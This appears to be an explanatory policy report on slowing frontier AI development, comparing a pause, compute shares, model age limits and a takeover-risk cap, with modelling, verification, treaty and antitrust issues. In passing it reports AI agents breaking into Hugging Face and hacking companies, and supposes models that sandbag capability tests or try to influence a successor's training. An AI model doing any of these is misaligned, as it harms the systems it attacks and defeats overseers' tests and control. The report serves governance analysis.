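A week after the July letter, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose figures Gan uses, suggested how a government could do what the signatories wanted. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes four kinds of limit:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies use all their computing power to serve customers, and none to improve their AI.
- **Minimum shares.** Companies use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. That leaves 5% for making AI more capable.
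- **An age limit on research models.** Companies may use a model for AI research only if they finished training it at least nine months earlier. This is at least three times as long as the wait Amodei proposes.
- **A cap on risk.** Each company must keep the existential risk from its work below, for example, 1% a month.

The project's staff would ideally like the government to cap the risk each company poses. Several outside assessors with employee-level access to a company would estimate the chance that the company's work would lead to an irreversible AI takeover during a set future period, and the regulator would take a weighted average of their estimates. A company above the cap would have to slow down or make its work safer. It could switch to a less efficient but safer design, or withdraw a model caught trying to influence the training of its successor. Under a limit on computing power,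 a company would get no credit for either step.

If three companies each took a 1% risk of a takeover every month, the chance of a takeover would be about 42% after 18 months and 60% after 30. The AI Futures Project compares the 1% figure with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It suggests such a high figure because its example assumes racing at full speed would carry a 75% risk, and a well-run cap could reduce this only to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

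### Whether a cap would cost the lead

A strict cap on monthly risk could delay American companies so long that China overtakes them. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when a government can promise both to stay under such a cap and to avoid falling too far behind schedule.

Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's example, as in his model of competing labs. In that example, takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, and the companies can delay by up to 12 months, which is roughly how long the project thinks China would need to catch up if American progress stopped. Gan sets the cap at about 1.6% a month for each of three companies.

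Without any safety research, the final AI would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so safety research must halve the danger almost six times. In Gan's central case, a company that put all its computing power into safety would need 2.9 months for each halving, or about 17 months in total. It has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of delay. If safety research were only 57% as productive as in the central case, the company would need all its computing power for the whole 30 months to make the final AI safe enough, and would have none left to build it.

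Gan's solution is for the company to spend up to a year on safety research alone before making its AI more capable. Its computing power quadruples during that year. It can then do the development it would have done at full speed, using an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research.

Whether this works depends on the lowest productivity of safety research that the government can't rule out:

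| Lowest possible productivity, compared with Gan's central case | Can the government guarantee both promises? | Services customers lose over five years | Risk of catastrophe at that productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 57% | No, whatever the rule | – | – |
| Between 57% and 69% | Unknown | – | – |
| 69% | Yes, with a year of safety research first | 13% | 8% |
| 100% | Yes, with 7.5 months of safety research first | 4.1% | 8% |

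Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, so a government can't tell which row applies. Gan chose his central case to match the AI Futures Project's guess that a cap could reduce the risk to 40%. A shorter lead also raises the minimum productivity. If China could catch up in seven months instead of twelve, the minimum would be about 69% instead of 57% by the same calculation.

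The plan would be hard on companies too. In the 69% case, customers get no service for two and a half years. A company with no customers would struggle to pay for more chips, but the model assumes the company's computing power keeps growing anyway. It also assumes that companies obey the rule and that regulators can measure the risk.

Gan's results give some reason to prefer a cruder limit. He tested the rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. Minimum shares of computing power lowered the risk of catastrophe in all ten, by 15 to 71 percentage points. The cap's effect ranged from lowering the risk by 74 points to raising it by 24. A slowdown can raise the risk when safety research achieves little, because people then spend more months with a dangerous model that isn't becoming much safer.

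Gan and the AI Futures Project also disagree about when to slow down. The project wants most of the extra time late in the process, when the risk is greatest and more capable AIs can help with safety research. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause for safety research helps most at the beginning, because knowledge gained early protects people from every later model. A pause at that point cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. Waiting about nine months is better only if safety research becomes three times as productive as AI improves and half of the early knowledge stops being useful. Even then, waiting lowers the final risk only from 30% to 27%.

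### What inspectors can check

Computing power is the easiest thing to verify. Frontier companies need large data centres, and Gan cites research suggesting that inspectors can detect these centres and tell training from ordinary use. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could enforce a pause on American companies almost immediately. Auditors inside a company could check that its customers are real and that it isn't training new models on the answers it sells them. Interviews with whistleblowers might be sufficient if the penalties were harsh enough.

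A treaty with China would need stronger evidence of compliance, since a government can tamper with equipment or hide a data centre more easily than a company can. The AI Futures Project recommends developing verification hardware, such as devices that monitor traffic between chips. If governments agreed to a slowdown before such devices were ready, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips to convince the other. Inspectors would also need to look for "dark compute", meaning unmonitored chips outside the agreement.

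It is harder to check what researchers are doing with the chips. A project to make a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, may make it both safer and more useful. The AI Futures Project would therefore require companies to publish the results of their safety research and most of the code. A company that passed off capabilities work as safety research would pay for the work and then have to share it with its competitors. However, companies might keep their best methods out of the experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the safety research less relevant to their real models.

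Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress makes mutual restraint harder to sustain, so unreleased models are a particular problem. Evaluators inside the companies could help, but Zvi says they aren't getting the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. A company could also train a model to do badly on tests of its research ability. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on research tasks and seeing whether its scores jumped.

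The evaluators' independence also matters. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and will pay it $1 billion over five years. An evaluator may hesitate to criticise a client that pays it that much.

A cap on the risk of an AI takeover comes closest to limiting what people fear, but it is also the limit that inspectors are least able to verify. No instrument can measure this risk, so assessors would have to put a figure on something that has never happened. METR's report on the risks at several companies contains no numerical estimate. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could encourage high ones to punish a company it disliked, which is a realistic worry after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Limits on computing power are harder to abuse in this way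 because they apply equally to every company.

### Rivals who stay outside

Even if American companies all obeyed a common rule, they could still lose to a country that didn't join. The AI Futures Project gives several reasons to start with a domestic slowdown anyway. The United States would gain experience of regulation that it could later use in a treaty, and China might follow its example for its own safety. American companies could speed up again if China came close to overtaking them. The slowdown would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less advanced ones to copy. The project therefore thinks China would need about a year to catch up, although it estimates the current gap at four to eight months.

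A national rule also allows a longer slowdown than one company's restraint does. A company that slows down alone may lose its place to an American competitor in three months. If every American company slows down, they can wait as long as their lead over foreign developers lasts. Even so, the AI Futures Project expects a domestic slowdown to gain at most a year or so, whereas an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

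Governments might use access to chips to persuade others to join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, to certify each country's AI regulations. Countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. This could be a powerful incentive for China, whose developers still depend on American chips, but it would weaken as China learned to make its own.

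Such pressure may also make an agreement harder to reach. Amodei supports restricting chip exports to China and wants to prevent it from overtaking the United States during a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" and exclude China from the global governance of AI. China has little reason to accept an agreement that would keep it permanently in second place.

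An agreement could also be dangerous when it ended. During a long slowdown, companies would keep acquiring chips they couldn't use to improve their AI. If the agreement collapsed, they could use them all at once, and progress might be faster than if there had been no slowdown. For this reason, the AI Futures Project's plan for an international agreement includes what it calls "mutually assured compute destruction", which Fudenberg and Koh describe as a threat to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres.

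### Competition law and the interests of the leaders

American companies could get into legal trouble if they agreed to slow down. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, restricts agreements by competitors to limit their output, and a court might treat a promise to delay better models as such an agreement. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection. The law firm recommends involving the government and perhaps asking Congress for a new exemption. Amodei also acknowledges that some of the most useful coordination would need government support.

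The law doesn't stop a company from slowing down on its own or admitting evaluators. This may be one reason Altman could match Amodei's promise about evaluators within hours, while a joint limit on speed has made no progress.

Competition law exists because companies often benefit from restricting competition, and critics suspect this is happening here. The American Conservative argues that regulation would create an AI cartel, because only large, established companies could afford to comply. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, makes a similar complaint and adds that Amodei doesn't explain who would keep the regulators honest. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it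 down.

How a limit affects competition depends on its design. If every company may use only 5% of its computing power to improve its AI, the company with the most chips stays ahead. Amodei's waiting period could instead let followers catch up. In Anthropic's own trial, the wait applies only to a new model that advances the frontier. If Congress adopted the same test, the leader would have to wait while a company slightly behind carried on. A start-up making videos or medical software could continue under either rule if the law covered only frontier developers.

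OpenAI has accepted Karpf's main point, at least in writing. *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI, and that people should decide it through democratic processes. This was difficult in 2026 because the elected president had already made up his mind about the pace.

### A president who won't slow down

Trump rejected Amodei's appeal in September, and his government would have to negotiate and enforce any agreement with China. He signed the accord with six companies later that month, so he doesn't oppose every safety measure, but he has refused to limit the speed of AI development.

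Congress could pass a speed limit without Trump's support, but if he vetoed it, overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report on Amodei's essay. This gives a bill a better chance of passing Congress, although some Democrats may prefer Casar and Sanders's ban to a speed limit.

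The AI Futures Project thinks a U.S. state government might be able to enforce some of its proposals, and Amodei wants any federal law to leave states free to go further. States can regulate companies that do business there, but they can't sign treaties with other countries such as China.

### Whether public attention helps

AI companies attracted attention by losing control of their own agents, which people who feared that attention would start a race had not expected. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A week later, AI workers published their letter. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman, who had long favoured rapid progress, said that the break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that the world might have to pace AI development. In September, state legislators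 called reports of AI agents hacking companies a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Amodei gave the attack as one of his two main reasons for calling for a slowdown.

Some of this support had other causes. More than a thousand people are unlikely to have agreed on a letter in a week unless many were already worried, and Amodei's other reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. But the attack made the danger much easier to explain to people outside the industry. The German advance in 1940 had a similar effect on the American physicists who had resisted Szilard's plan for secrecy.

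Attention had a different effect on the two governments. Trump answered the call for a slowdown by talking about winning, and a Chinese state newspaper described the call as a plot against China. The attack could be used to argue for either slowing down or competing harder. An official might decide that nobody should build such agents until companies can control them. A military planner might notice that hundreds of agents had broken into a well-defended company by working together, and want similar agents for the army.

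The planner's argument is easier to act on because a government can order a crash programme the same day, while inspectors need equipment, access and an agreement about what to look for. The July letter asked the US government to help develop those tools before anyone needed them. If a worse accident happens first, leaders in Washington and Beijing may both want to stop but have no way to check that the other has.
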